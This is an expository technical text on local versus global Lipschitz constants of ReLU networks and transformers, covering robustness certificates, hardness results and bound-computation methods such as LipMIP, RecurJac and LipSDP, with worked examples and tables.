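"Local Lipschitz constant" has several meanings in the literature, and they can give very different numbers for the same network. Liang and Huang's definition, the one used so far, takes the largest ratio over all pairs of inputs in a region. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, instead fix one input $x_0$ and compare it with every other input in the region $\mathcal X$:

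$$L(x_0,\mathcal X)=\sup_{x\in\mathcal X,\;x\ne x_0}\frac{\|f(x)-f(x_0)\|}{\|x-x_0\|}.$$

This anchored constant cannot exceed the constant over pairs, and it is enough for a certificate, because robustness at $x_0$ depends only on how $x_0$ compares with its neighbours.

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, use "local Lipschitz constant" for the norm of the Jacobian at a single input. That norm describes only the effect of infinitely small changes to the input. Avant and Morgansen note that it estimates sensitivity but generally gives no meaningful guarantee.

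Experimenters often report an average. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) search near each test image $x$ for an $x'$ that makes the ratio of output change to input change as large as possible, then average these ratios over the test images. The search follows the gradient for ten steps, as an attack would. It may miss the worst $x'$, so the result can be too low for a certificate. Averaging also hides extremes. If 99 images have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 1,000, the average is about 11. Yang and colleagues measure the output change in the $\ell_1$ norm and the input change in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so their figures are not comparable with Euclidean ones.

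For the clipped line with $k=100$, all four quantities are easy to work out at $x=1$ on a ball of radius 1, which contains the inputs from 0 to 2.

| Quantity at $x=1$ | Value | Radius it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio over pairs in the ball | 100 | 0.01 |
| Largest ratio anchored at $x=1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Size of the derivative at $x=1$ | 0 | unlimited |
| Ratio found by a gradient search that starts in the flat part | 0 | unlimited |

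The radii in the last two rows are wrong, since a change larger than 1 alters the prediction. The gradient search fails because the score is flat around its starting point. A random starting point in the ball would land on the steep part only about once in 200 tries.

The anchored constant gives the exact answer, but the constant over pairs is no better than the global constant because it includes the steep stretch between 0 and 0.01. Shrinking the ball to a radius of 0.99 removes that stretch and raises the certificate from 0.01 to 0.99. A local certificate can therefore depend heavily on both the size of the ball and the definition of the constant. From here on, "local constant" again means the largest ratio over pairs unless stated otherwise.

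### One steep place is enough

The global constant is the largest of the local ones. For any radius $r>0$,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_x\,\mathrm{Lip}\big(f;B(x,r)\big),$$

provided that the domain is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. To see why, take two inputs that are far apart and cut the line between them into steps shorter than $r$. If every local constant is at most $\Lambda$, each step changes the output by at most $\Lambda$ times its length. Adding up the steps, the total change is at most $\Lambda$ times the full distance, so the global constant is at most $\Lambda$ too.

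Letting the steps shrink gives the version with Jacobians. In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) quote the standard theorem that if a function is differentiable on the whole space and has a finite Lipschitz constant, that constant is the supremum of the Jacobian's norm over all inputs. The same holds for a ReLU network if the supremum excludes the kinks, where the Jacobian does not exist.

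On a non-convex set of inputs, the global constant can exceed all the local constants on small balls. If the clipped line accepted only inputs from the two classes, $x\le-1$ and $x\ge1$, every local constant on a ball of radius below 2 would be 0, but the points −1 and 1 would still give a global constant of $2/2=1$. Castin and colleagues state the Jacobian version for any connected open set, but connectedness is not quite enough. In a horseshoe-shaped region, a function can rise gently from one tip to the other and so take very different values at the tips, which are close together. Balls and the full range of pixel values are convex, so this problem does not arise for them.

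The global constant is therefore large if the function is steep anywhere, including at inputs that look like static and that nobody will ever give the network.

### Liang and Huang's proof for neural networks

The clipped line is a simple example with one input and two classes, but Liang and Huang prove the result in general. Their Proposition 2 states that whenever the data are separated, a network can have 100% robust accuracy and an arbitrarily large global constant.

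Data are separated if any two points of different classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, where $\varepsilon$ is the attack radius. Liang and Huang defend this premise by arguing that a reasonable attack doesn't change what people see in a picture. If every picture within $\varepsilon$ of a cat still looks like a cat to people, and every picture within $\varepsilon$ of a dog still looks like a dog, then no picture can be within $\varepsilon$ of both.

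We now put a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around every data point and merge the balls of each class into one region. We define a function $h$ that equals 1 on the region of class 1, 2 on the region of class 2, and so on, and is undefined in the gaps. This function is continuous because it is constant on each region and the separation keeps the regions from touching.

The next step uses a universal approximation theorem, under which feedforward networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set as closely as one likes. Liang and Huang's version covers ReLU and practically every other common activation. It guarantees a network whose output differs from $h$ by at most 0.1 everywhere in the regions. The network predicts the label nearest to its output, so it is right throughout the ball around every data point. This result, their Theorem 2, establishes that a perfectly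 robust network exists.

To make the constant large, they add a steep step away from the data. Suppose that all pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Liang and Huang extend $h$ to two boxes, one where every coordinate lies between 2 and 3 and one where every coordinate lies between $u$ and 4, with $u$ slightly above 3. They set $h$ to −1.1 on the first box and 0.1 on the second. A network within 0.1 of $h$ must have an output of at most −1 at the corner $(3,\dots,3)$ and at least 0 at the corner $(u,\dots,u)$. With $n$ input numbers, the Euclidean constant is therefore at least

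$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n\,(u-3)},$$

which grows without limit as $u$ approaches 3. The requirements near the data have not changed, so the robust accuracy is still 100%. Rescaling could not have produced this result, because multiplying the outputs by 10 would move them away from the correct labels.

The result still holds if inputs must stay in the pixel range, but the proof needs a small change. The steep step lies at pixel values around 3, and a program that rejects values outside 0 to 1 would block those inputs, so the proof as written does not show that the constant is large on actual pictures. The pixel range is a connected cube, so a finite number of closed regions that do not touch cannot fill it. There must be some open space between the classes, and two tiny boxes placed close together in that space can replace the boxes outside the cube.

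At the common attack size of 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the balls around all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures together fill less than one part in $10^{3000}$ of the cube of valid pixel values. Even with inputs restricted to this cube, a network therefore has plenty of room to be steep outside the balls, where steepness doesn't affect its robustness to attacks of that size on these pictures. An attacker who can make larger changes may be able to reach the steep regions.

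The existence proof refutes the claim that a network with a large global constant must be fragile, but it doesn't show that training produces robust networks of this kind. The approximation theorem used here puts no limit on the size of the network, and defining $h$ requires knowing every data point that could occur and its label. Liang and Huang present their theorem as an advance on an earlier one by Yang and colleagues, whose function may be impossible to run on a computer. Liang and Huang's function is a network, but constructing either function requires knowledge of the data distribution.

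The ratios Leino and colleagues measured suggest that trained networks, too, are steeper away from typical data than near it. But they compared a maximum with an average, so some of the test images may also lie in steep regions.

### Separated data also allow a smooth classifier

The earlier theorem comes from Yang and colleagues, who prove that separated data always have a classifier that is both perfectly robust and smooth around the data. They call data $r$-separated if points of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. Their classifier has one output per class, the distance from the input to the nearest point of that class, divided by $r$:

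$$f_i(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal X^{(i)})}{r}.$$

The classifier predicts the class with the smallest output. At a data point of class $y$, the output for $y$ is 0, and every other output is at least $2r/r=2$. By the triangle inequality, moving the input changes its distance to any class by at most the length of the move. A move of less than $r$ therefore changes each output by less than 1, so the output for $y$ is still the smallest.

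For two classes they combine the distances into a single score,

$$f(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal X^-)-\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal X^+)}{2r}.$$

In the one-dimensional example, the classes are 2 apart, so $r=1$. Between −1 and 1, the formula gives $\big((x+1)-(1-x)\big)/2=x$, which is the clipped line with $k=1$. Beyond the data, the formula rises with slope 1/2, while the clipped line is flat.

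Yang and colleagues claim only that their function is smooth within a distance $r$ of the data. But the triangle inequality holds for any two inputs, so each output has a *global* constant of at most $1/r$. The same separated data can therefore have both a robust classifier with a very large global constant and another with a modest one.

This applies to real images only if their classes are separated. Yang and colleagues checked four datasets by finding, for each image, the nearest training image with a different label. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains larger photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes. Distances are in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and the last column is half the smallest distance between training images of different classes, the radius at which the balls of two classes would begin to touch.

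| Data | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Radius at which balls touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The usual attack radius is smaller than the touching radius in every row, by a factor of 1.5 on SVHN and more than 3 in the other rows. To get the SVHN figure, Yang and colleagues had to remove a pair of duplicates with different labels and one very noisy image from the 73,257 training images. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images.

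Separation is a weaker property than it may sound. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, a distance of 0.212 means that two CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness steps in at least one of their 3,072 numbers. Pictures of the same class may be just as far apart, and a new picture of a cat may be closer to some dog in the training set than to any cat. The classifier in the theorem avoids this problem because it measures distances to every cat and dog picture that could occur. If it can measure distances only to training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training image and is not guaranteed to classify new images correctly.

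Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about whole distributions, while they measured only samples. Very close pairs from different classes could exist in the distribution, but they must be rare, since hardly any turned up. The measurements therefore suggest that overlapping classes are not what makes current networks fragile on these datasets. Training a network to come close to the ideal classifier is a separate problem. Yang and colleagues also measured local smoothness in networks trained with several methods.

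### Leino and colleagues' reply

Even if only the neighbourhoods of the data matter, a global constant can in principle certify robustness as well as local constants can. Leino and colleagues show this for a classifier $f$ with two classes and a finite set $S$ of inputs (Theorem 3). If local constants certify $f$ at every point of $S$ with radius $\varepsilon$, then there is another function $g$ that makes the same predictions on $S$ and whose *global* constant certifies each of those points with the same radius.

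The proof first shows that points of $S$ with different predictions are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. If two such points were at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, their midpoint would be within $\varepsilon$ of both, and $f$ would have to give it both predictions.

Next, divide the whole space into cells, one for each point of $S$, so that each cell contains the inputs closer to its point than to any other. This is called a Voronoi tessellation. Some of the walls between cells separate points with different predictions, and together these walls form a boundary $B$. The new function is the distance to this boundary, with a sign for the predicted class:

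$$g(x)=\pm\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,B)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The global constant of $g$ is at most $1/\varepsilon$. For two inputs on the same side of the boundary $B$, this follows from the triangle inequality. For two inputs on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses $B$, so their distances to $B$ sum to at most the distance between them.

It remains to show that every point of $S$ is far enough from the boundary. Take any place $b$ on $B$. It is equally far from two points $p$ and $q$ of $S$ with different predictions, and no other point of $S$ is closer. Since $p$ and $q$ are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, $b$ must be more than $\varepsilon$ from both, and hence from all of $S$. The score of every point in $S$ therefore has a size above 1, and dividing it by the global constant gives a certified radius above $\varepsilon$. (The published proof uses a separation of only $\varepsilon$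 at this step, which would give half the required distance, but the earlier lemma supplies the missing factor of 2.)

In the running example, let $S$ contain the points −1 and 1 and let $\varepsilon=0.9$. Local constants certify both points for the network with $k=100$. The boundary between the two cells is at 0, so the construction replaces the steep step with the gentler straight line $g(x)=x/0.9$, whose global certificate at $x=1$ is exactly 1.

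The proof uses the local constants only to establish that $f$ is robust on $S$, so any other evidence of robustness would work equally well. For a finite set of points with given labels, these three conditions are therefore equivalent: (1) some classifier labels the points correctly and is robust at all of them with radius $\varepsilon$; (2) differently labelled points are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart; and (3) some function's global constant certifies all the points.

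This is consistent with Liang and Huang's result that a robust network can have a large global constant, so a large constant is not evidence of fragility. Leino and colleagues show that, for any finite set of points, a robust classifier does not need a large constant relative to its margins. The networks with $k=100$ and $k=1$ illustrate both results.

The theorem does not improve the certificate of a network that one already has. For the network with $k=100$, the global certificate at $x=1$ remains 0.01, and only a local constant can raise it. The theorem also does not require $g$ to resemble $f$ away from $S$. Because $g$ has the boundary of a nearest-neighbour classifier, it may do much worse on new pictures than the network it replaces. Leino and colleagues warn that suitable networks may be hard to obtain by training, and that a loose upper bound can still be an obstacle. The theorem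 removes one objection to global constants in principle, but their practical value depends on how well networks trained with them perform.

### Self-attention has no finite global constant

A ReLU network always has a finite global Lipschitz constant, though it may be far too pessimistic, but a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, usually has none. This is because of self-attention, a layer that takes a sequence of vectors, one for each piece of text or patch of an image, and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them after a linear map. The weights depend on the vectors themselves. Kim and colleagues proved that the standard form, dot-product self-attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant in any $\ell_p$ norm if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

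Their proof is easiest to follow when each vector is a single number. Leaving out the linear map, the output at position $i$ is

$$f_i(x)=\sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}},$$

where $a$ is a learned weight. If $x_i=0$, all exponents are 0 and every input gets the same weight, $1/N$ in a sequence of length $N$. A small increase in $x_i$ shifts weight towards the larger inputs if $a$ is positive, and the shift has more effect the more spread out the inputs are. The derivative works out as

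$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=\frac1N+a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N).$$

The variance has no upper limit, so neither does the derivative. For $a=1$, the sequence $(0,R,-R)$ has a variance of $2R^2/3$, and the derivative at the first position is 1 for $R=1$, 67 for $R=10$ and about 6,667 for $R=100$. When $R=100$, moving the first input from 0 to 0.05 changes its output from 0 to about 99.

Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the dot product with the negative squared distance between the transformed vectors and using the same matrix to transform both. They prove that this L2 self-attention has a finite global constant for every sequence length $N$, with a Euclidean upper bound that grows roughly like $\sqrt N\log N$.

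Another option is to keep the standard layer and limit its inputs, since the constant is finite on any bounded set. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats this restriction as harmless in practice, on the grounds that the set of possible inputs is finite. But the resulting constant may be too large to be useful. Castin and colleagues prove that if no vector is longer than $R$, the constant grows at most like the square root of the sequence length, multiplied by a factor that depends on $R$ and the layer's weights. For very long sequences, they give another bound that does not depend on the length but grows like $R^2e^{CR^2}$, where $C$ depends on the weights. They also construct inputs for which growth of this kind occurs.

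Most transformers limit the inputs to self-attention by normalising each vector first. The normalisation layer's learned parameters determine the size of the vectors, so $R$ depends only on those parameters. But a layer that divides a vector by its length is extremely sensitive when that length is close to zero. Two opposite vectors of length 0.001 are 0.002 apart before normalisation and 2 apart afterwards, a ratio of 1,000. Practical versions add a small number to the denominator, which keeps the constant finite but may leave it very large.

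*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) gives a bound for a rescaled form of attention that depends on the lengths of its vectors. This attention compares "query" and "key" vectors to find weights, then uses the weights to average "value" vectors. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 if all these vectors have length 1. In general, the bound is the larger of 1 and the length of the values times the length of the queries or keys, whichever are longer. If all the lengths are 10, the bound is 100.

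As with the clipped line, the function is steep only in special places. At $(50,100,-100)$, practically all the weight falls on the input 100, so a small change in the first input has almost no effect on its output. Castin and colleagues prove more generally that, for a fixed sequence length and very large vectors, the Jacobian's norm stays below a limit that does not depend on $R$, except on a set of inputs with zero volume.

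Ordinary text does not seem to produce the worst cases. Castin and colleagues measured the Jacobian's norm in the self-attention layers of two language models, BERT and GPT-2. The norm grew like the fourth root of the sequence length for ordinary text, and like the square root for inputs they designed to be difficult. Making the sequence 16 times longer would thus double the norm for ordinary text and quadruple it for the difficult inputs.

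A bound for a particular input can use this. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives such a bound, which depends on how the attention weights are spread over the sequence. On 5,000 ImageNet images, each split into 196 patches, it was tighter than earlier bounds across all the attention layers of ViT-L, a large image transformer.

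## Why local constants are hard to compute

The local constant around an image can give a much stronger robustness guarantee than the global constant, but it is much harder to compute. For a ReLU network, it is the largest norm among a finite set of Jacobians, and that set can double in size with each added hidden unit. Researchers therefore mostly compute upper bounds instead, and they have to repeat the work for every image.

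### One Jacobian for each activation pattern

A ReLU unit has slope 1 when it is on and slope 0 when it is off. The activation pattern of an input is the record of which units are on. While the pattern stays the same, the network is a linear map plus a fixed vector, and its Jacobian is

$$J=W_K D_{K-1}W_{K-1}\cdots D_1W_1,$$

where $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit of layer $k$ that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Each pattern holds in regions of the input space with flat sides, and the Jacobian can change only where an input crosses from one region into another. The local constant on a ball is therefore the largest norm of $J$ over all patterns that occur in the ball.

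Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, prove that the local Lipschitz constant equals the largest Jacobian norm in the region, even for functions with kinks. At a kink, they use every weighted average of the nearby Jacobians. The norm of an average cannot exceed the largest norm among the Jacobians being averaged, so kinks do not raise the maximum.

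Software can still compute the wrong slope where the input to a ReLU is 0. The function $2x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But the PyTorch library treats the slope of ReLU at 0 as 0, so it returns a slope of 2 for this function at $x=0$. Jordan and Dimakis prove that for almost all choices of weights, such errors cannot occur.

A network with $n$ hidden units has $2^n$ conceivable patterns, though not all of them need occur. In a network with one hidden layer and $d$ inputs, each unit switches along a flat boundary, and $n$ such boundaries cut the space into at most

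$$\binom n0+\binom n1+\cdots+\binom nd$$

regions. With 2 inputs and 20 units that makes 211 patterns, far fewer than $2^{20}$, which is about a million. But once there are at least as many inputs as units, all $2^n$ patterns can occur, and a picture has thousands of inputs.

The local constant is usually easy to compute on a small ball because few units can switch inside it. If $k$ units can switch, at most $2^k$ activation patterns are possible. A first-layer unit with weights $w$ and pre-activation $z$ at the centre of the ball cannot switch within a Euclidean distance of $|z|/\|w\|_2$. If the ball is so small that no unit in any layer switches, the network has a single Jacobian on it, and the norm of that Jacobian is the exact local constant.

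A unit that stays off throughout the ball can be deleted, and one that stays on is linear and can be merged into the next layer. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) similarly replace a network with a smaller one that computes the same function near the chosen input. Their method uses a semidefinite program to compute an upper bound, then tests whether the bound is exact. They need the smaller network because the method becomes intractable with hundreds of ReLU units.

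### What the hardness results prove

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network's global Euclidean Lipschitz constant is at most a given number, even for networks of the form $M_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(M_1x)$, which have one hidden layer and no biases. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this for every such network in time polynomial in the network's size.

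A network with one output shows where the difficulty comes from. Let unit $i$ have incoming weights $w_i$ and outgoing weight $c_i$, and let $\sigma_i$ be 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. The squared length of the gradient is

$$\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_i c_i w_i\Big\|_2^2=\sum_{i,j}\sigma_i\sigma_j\,c_ic_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j).$$

If the $w_i$ are linearly independent, every pattern occurs, so one has to maximise this expression over all strings of zeros and ones. Whether switching a unit on increases the expression depends on which others are on, because their contributions may add up or cancel. Maximising a convex quadratic function over the corners of a cube is NP-hard, and Scaman and Virmaux reduce this problem to computing the Lipschitz constant.

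The theorem about the global constant also has a consequence for local ones. Without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number doesn't change which units are active, so every activation pattern the network can produce occurs in every ball around the origin, however small. On such a ball the local constant equals the global one and is just as hard to compute. The local constant on a small ball is easy to compute only when the ball's centre is away from the kinks, and in a network without biases all the kinks meet at the origin.

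Jordan and Dimakis show that even a rough approximation of the local constant can be hard to compute. They consider ReLU networks with one output and $d$ inputs, with input changes measured in the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm. Assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor of order $d^{1-c}$, for any constant $c>0$. The error factor that such an algorithm must allow for therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs.

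The proof turns a graph into a network. An independent set is a set of vertices in a graph, no two of which share an edge, and the size of the largest one is hard to approximate. Jordan and Dimakis give each vertex one input and pass it through the clipped line with slope 1 from the previous section, which keeps values between −1 and 1. Each vertex also gets a ReLU unit that turns on only when its own input is very close to 1 and the inputs of all its neighbours are very close to −1. Two neighbouring vertices therefore cannot both have their units on, so the vertices whose units are on always form an independent set.

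The output weights make each active unit contribute exactly 1 to the sum of the absolute slopes, which is the Lipschitz constant for $\ell_\infty$ changes. In a graph with three vertices in a row, $a$–$b$–$c$, the units for $a$ and $c$ are on near the input $(1,-1,1)$, with gradients $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,0)$ and $(0,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Their sum is $(\tfrac12,-1,\tfrac12)$, whose absolute values add up to 2, the size of the largest independent set. If an edge also joined $a$ and $c$, only one unit could be on at a time and the constant would be 1.

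The proof takes the region to be the whole input space, but the steepest points all lie inside the cube with coordinates between −1 and 1. Computing the network's Lipschitz constant on that $\ell_\infty$ ball is therefore just as hard. Replacing $x$ by $x/r$ shrinks the cube to radius $r$, which extends the result to small balls.

Both theorems are about the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works for every network, but the constant of a trained classifier may be much easier to compute than that of a network built to encode a graph. They also do not settle whether a fast algorithm could approximate the Euclidean constant.

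### Interval propagation in a small network

The cheapest way to use the ball is to bound the input of each unit and see which units could switch. Consider the score

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2+1.5)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_1+x_2+1)-1.3$$

near the point $(0,0)$, where it equals 1.2. If each coordinate can change by at most $r$, the input of the first unit lies between $1.5-3r$ and $1.5+3r$, and that of the second between $1-4r$ and $1+4r$. Mark a unit "on" if its whole interval is positive, "off" if it is negative, and "undecided" if it contains 0.

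The gradient is $s_1(2,1)+s_2(-3,1)$, where $s_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is on, 0 if it is off, and any value from 0 to 1 if its state is undetermined.

With $r=0.2$, both units are on. The gradient is $(-1,2)$ everywhere in the ball, and the constant for $\ell_\infty$ changes is $1+2=3$.

With $r=0.4$, the second unit is on at some points in the ball and off at others. The first entry of the gradient then lies between −1 and 2, and the second between 1 and 2. The interval bound adds the largest absolute value of each entry, which gives $2+2=4$. But the only two gradients in the ball are $(-1,2)$ and $(2,1)$, and the absolute values of each sum to 3. The interval bound is too high because it combines the second entry from when the unit is on with the first entry from when it is off.

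With $r=0.6$, both units are undecided. The first entry of the gradient lies between −3 and 2 and the second between 0 and 2, so the bound is 5. The true constant is 4, reached where only the second unit is on and the gradient is $(-3,1)$. The two units are never both off in this ball, but this cannot be deduced from the marks alone.

| Radius of the ball | First unit's input | Second unit's input | Interval bound | True local constant | Radius certified by the interval bound |
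|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 to 2.1 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 3 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 to 2.7 | −0.6 to 2.6 | 4 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | −0.3 to 3.3 | −1.4 to 3.4 | 5 | 4 | 0.24 |

The certified radius is the score divided by the bound on the Lipschitz constant, capped at the ball's radius. Because of this cap, the smallest ball certifies the smallest radius even though it has the lowest bound. The largest ball's bound is so loose that it certifies a smaller radius than the middle ball's. The product bound is $4\times2=8$ and certifies a radius of only 0.15, while the nearest input with a score of 0 is 0.52 away.

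In a deeper network, the intervals for one layer feed into those for the next, so an overestimate in an early layer leaves more units undecided in later ones. The bounds on the derivatives also grow looser as the procedure works back from the output to the input. Jordan and Dimakis point out that this procedure is essentially Fast-Lip, a method from 2018.

### Exact search over undecided units

LipMIP, the method that Jordan and Dimakis introduce, finds the exact constant for $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ changes. It starts with intervals like those above and gives every undecided unit a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1. The difficult part is the product $y=ax$, which appears whenever a unit lets a value through or blocks it. If $x$ lies between $l\le0$ and $u\ge0$, four linear inequalities can replace the product:

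$$x-u(1-a)\le y\le x-l(1-a),\qquad la\le y\le ua.$$

The linear constraints force $y=x$ when $a=1$ and $y=0$ when $a=0$. The forward pass, which finds the activation pattern, and the backward pass, which finds the gradient, together become a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard solvers can handle such programs, but they take exponential time in the worst case. Letting each $a$ take fractional values gives an upper bound, LipLP, that is faster to compute.

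LipBaB also computes the exact constant, using a more direct search called branch and bound. It computes an interval bound, picks an undecided unit, and splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. The larger of the two bounds holds for the whole ball. In the example with $r=0.6$, setting the second unit to "off" lowers the bound to 3, but setting it to "on" leaves it at 5. Splitting the "on" case by the first unit gives 3 and 4, so the maximum is 4, the true constant. Each split can double the number of cases, but the search can drop any case whose bound is too low to affect the maximum.

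Jordan and Dimakis used exact values to measure the errors of other methods. They did this on $\ell_\infty$ balls of radius 0.1 for networks with three hidden layers of 20 units that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, and over the whole unit cube for networks with 10 inputs and 70 hidden units trained on synthetic data.

| Method | Type of result | Error on MNIST | Time | Error on synthetic data | Time |
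|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | lower bound | −42% | 0.33 s | −33% | 0.30 s |
| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | 21 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | exact | 0 | 69 s | 0 | 39 s |
| LipLP | upper bound | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | upper bound | +114% | 21 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| Product bound | upper bound | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% | under 0.001 s |

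On the small MNIST balls, Fast-Lip gives a tighter bound than LipSDP, whose bound does not depend on the ball. On the unit cube the order reverses, as expected when many units are undecided. The number of inputs also matters because LipSDP bounds the Euclidean constant. To cover input changes measured in $\ell_\infty$, that bound must be multiplied by the square root of the number of inputs, which is 28 for MNIST and about 3 for the synthetic data.

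Exact search quickly becomes too slow as networks grow. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, tested it on fully connected networks with 16 inputs. At 32 units per hidden layer, LipMIP found the constant, 12.13, in 16 seconds, and LipBaB found it in 3. At 64 units, LipMIP had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and its best upper bound was 102.64, about three times the product bound of 33.02, which takes almost no time to compute. Stopping the search early still gives a valid bound, but that bound is of little use if the search has barely begun.

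### Keeping the derivatives connected

RecurJac, an improved version of Fast-Lip, bounds the Jacobian recursively, layer by layer. Shi and colleagues show that RecurJac is a special case of their method, which uses sloping lines as bounds where RecurJac uses flat ones.

Suppose an undecided unit receives a derivative $J$ from the layers after it and passes $sJ$ back to the layers before it, with $s$ between 0 and 1. If $J$ can be anything from −1.5 to 1.5, an interval method records only that $sJ$ is also between −1.5 and 1.5. Shi and colleagues use the bound

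$$sJ\le\tfrac12(J+1.5),$$

which allows 1.5 when $J=1.5$ but only 0.75 when $J=0$ and nothing above 0 when $J=-1.5$. A similar line bounds $sJ$ from below. They prove that no other straight lines give tighter bounds over the range. Because each line still contains $J$, contributions that cancel further back can cancel in the bound as well.

They treat absolute values in the same way, and this is enough to close the gap in the example with $r=0.4$. The first entry of the gradient is $g_1=2-3s_2$, between −1 and 2, and the second is $g_2=1+s_2$. On that range $|g_1|\le\tfrac13g_1+\tfrac43$, so

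$$|g_1|+|g_2|\le\tfrac13(2-3s_2)+\tfrac43+1+s_2=3.$$

The terms with $s_2$ cancel, and the bound is exact. It certifies a radius of 0.4, while the interval bound certifies 0.3. With $r=0.6$ the same procedure gives 4.6, between the interval bound of 5 and the true constant of 4. Splitting on the second unit alone then lowers the bound to exactly 4, so branch and bound needs fewer cases when it starts from better bounds.

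Shi and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, using the $\ell_\infty$ norm to measure changes. The averages below are over the first 100 test images of each dataset.

| Network | Product bound | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Their time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
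| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, convolutional | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 4 layers, convolutional | 1.5 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

Splitting units for about 50 seconds lowered the first row's bound from 688 to 397, but lowered the second row's only from 5,473 to 5,459. On the fully connected MNIST network, LipMIP's bound after two minutes was 14,219. On the convolutional network, neither LipMIP nor LipBaB produced a bound in the time allowed.

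For the six-layer Tiny-ImageNet network, the new bound is about 3,500 times smaller than the product bound, but still too large to prove much. An $\ell_\infty$ certificate requires the margin to exceed twice the constant times the radius, so certifying a shift of 1/255 with a constant of 25,096 requires a margin of about 197. For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the same shift requires a margin of more than 8,000. Exact values are unavailable for networks of this size, so it is unclear how much of each bound is slack rather than real steepness inside the ball.

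### Semidefinite bounds on a ball

For every unit, LipSDP uses an inequality expressing that ReLU never reverses or enlarges a change in its input. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, adapt this method to a ball by first bounding every unit's input over the ball. If the bounds show that a unit is on throughout the ball, its output changes by exactly as much as its input, and if they show that it is off throughout, its output does not change. These equations replace the weaker inequality, which remains only for units that the bounds do not settle as on or off. The result is an upper bound on the local constant in the Euclidean norm.

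They report one MNIST image in detail. The network had 100, 50 and 50 hidden units, and they had trained it for robustness against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.05. At this image the Euclidean margin divided by $\sqrt2$ was 11.14. An $\ell_\infty$ change of size $\varepsilon$ can have a Euclidean length of up to $28\varepsilon$, since the picture has $784=28^2$ pixels, so the certified radius is

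$$\varepsilon=\frac{11.14}{28\,L}.$$

The global bound was 14.38, which gives a radius of 0.0277. For the local bound, Hashemi and colleagues searched for the ball whose radius equals the radius it certifies. They found a local bound of 6.75 and a radius of 0.0589, so the global radius was 53% smaller. The local certificate covered the whole range of changes used in training, while the global one covered about half.

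A factor of about two is much smaller than the differences in the bound-propagation table, but the comparison is fairer. Both numbers come from semidefinite programs, so the gap is due to restricting the inputs, not to the looseness of multiplying norms. The result covers only one image and a small network, so it does not show how large the gain usually is.

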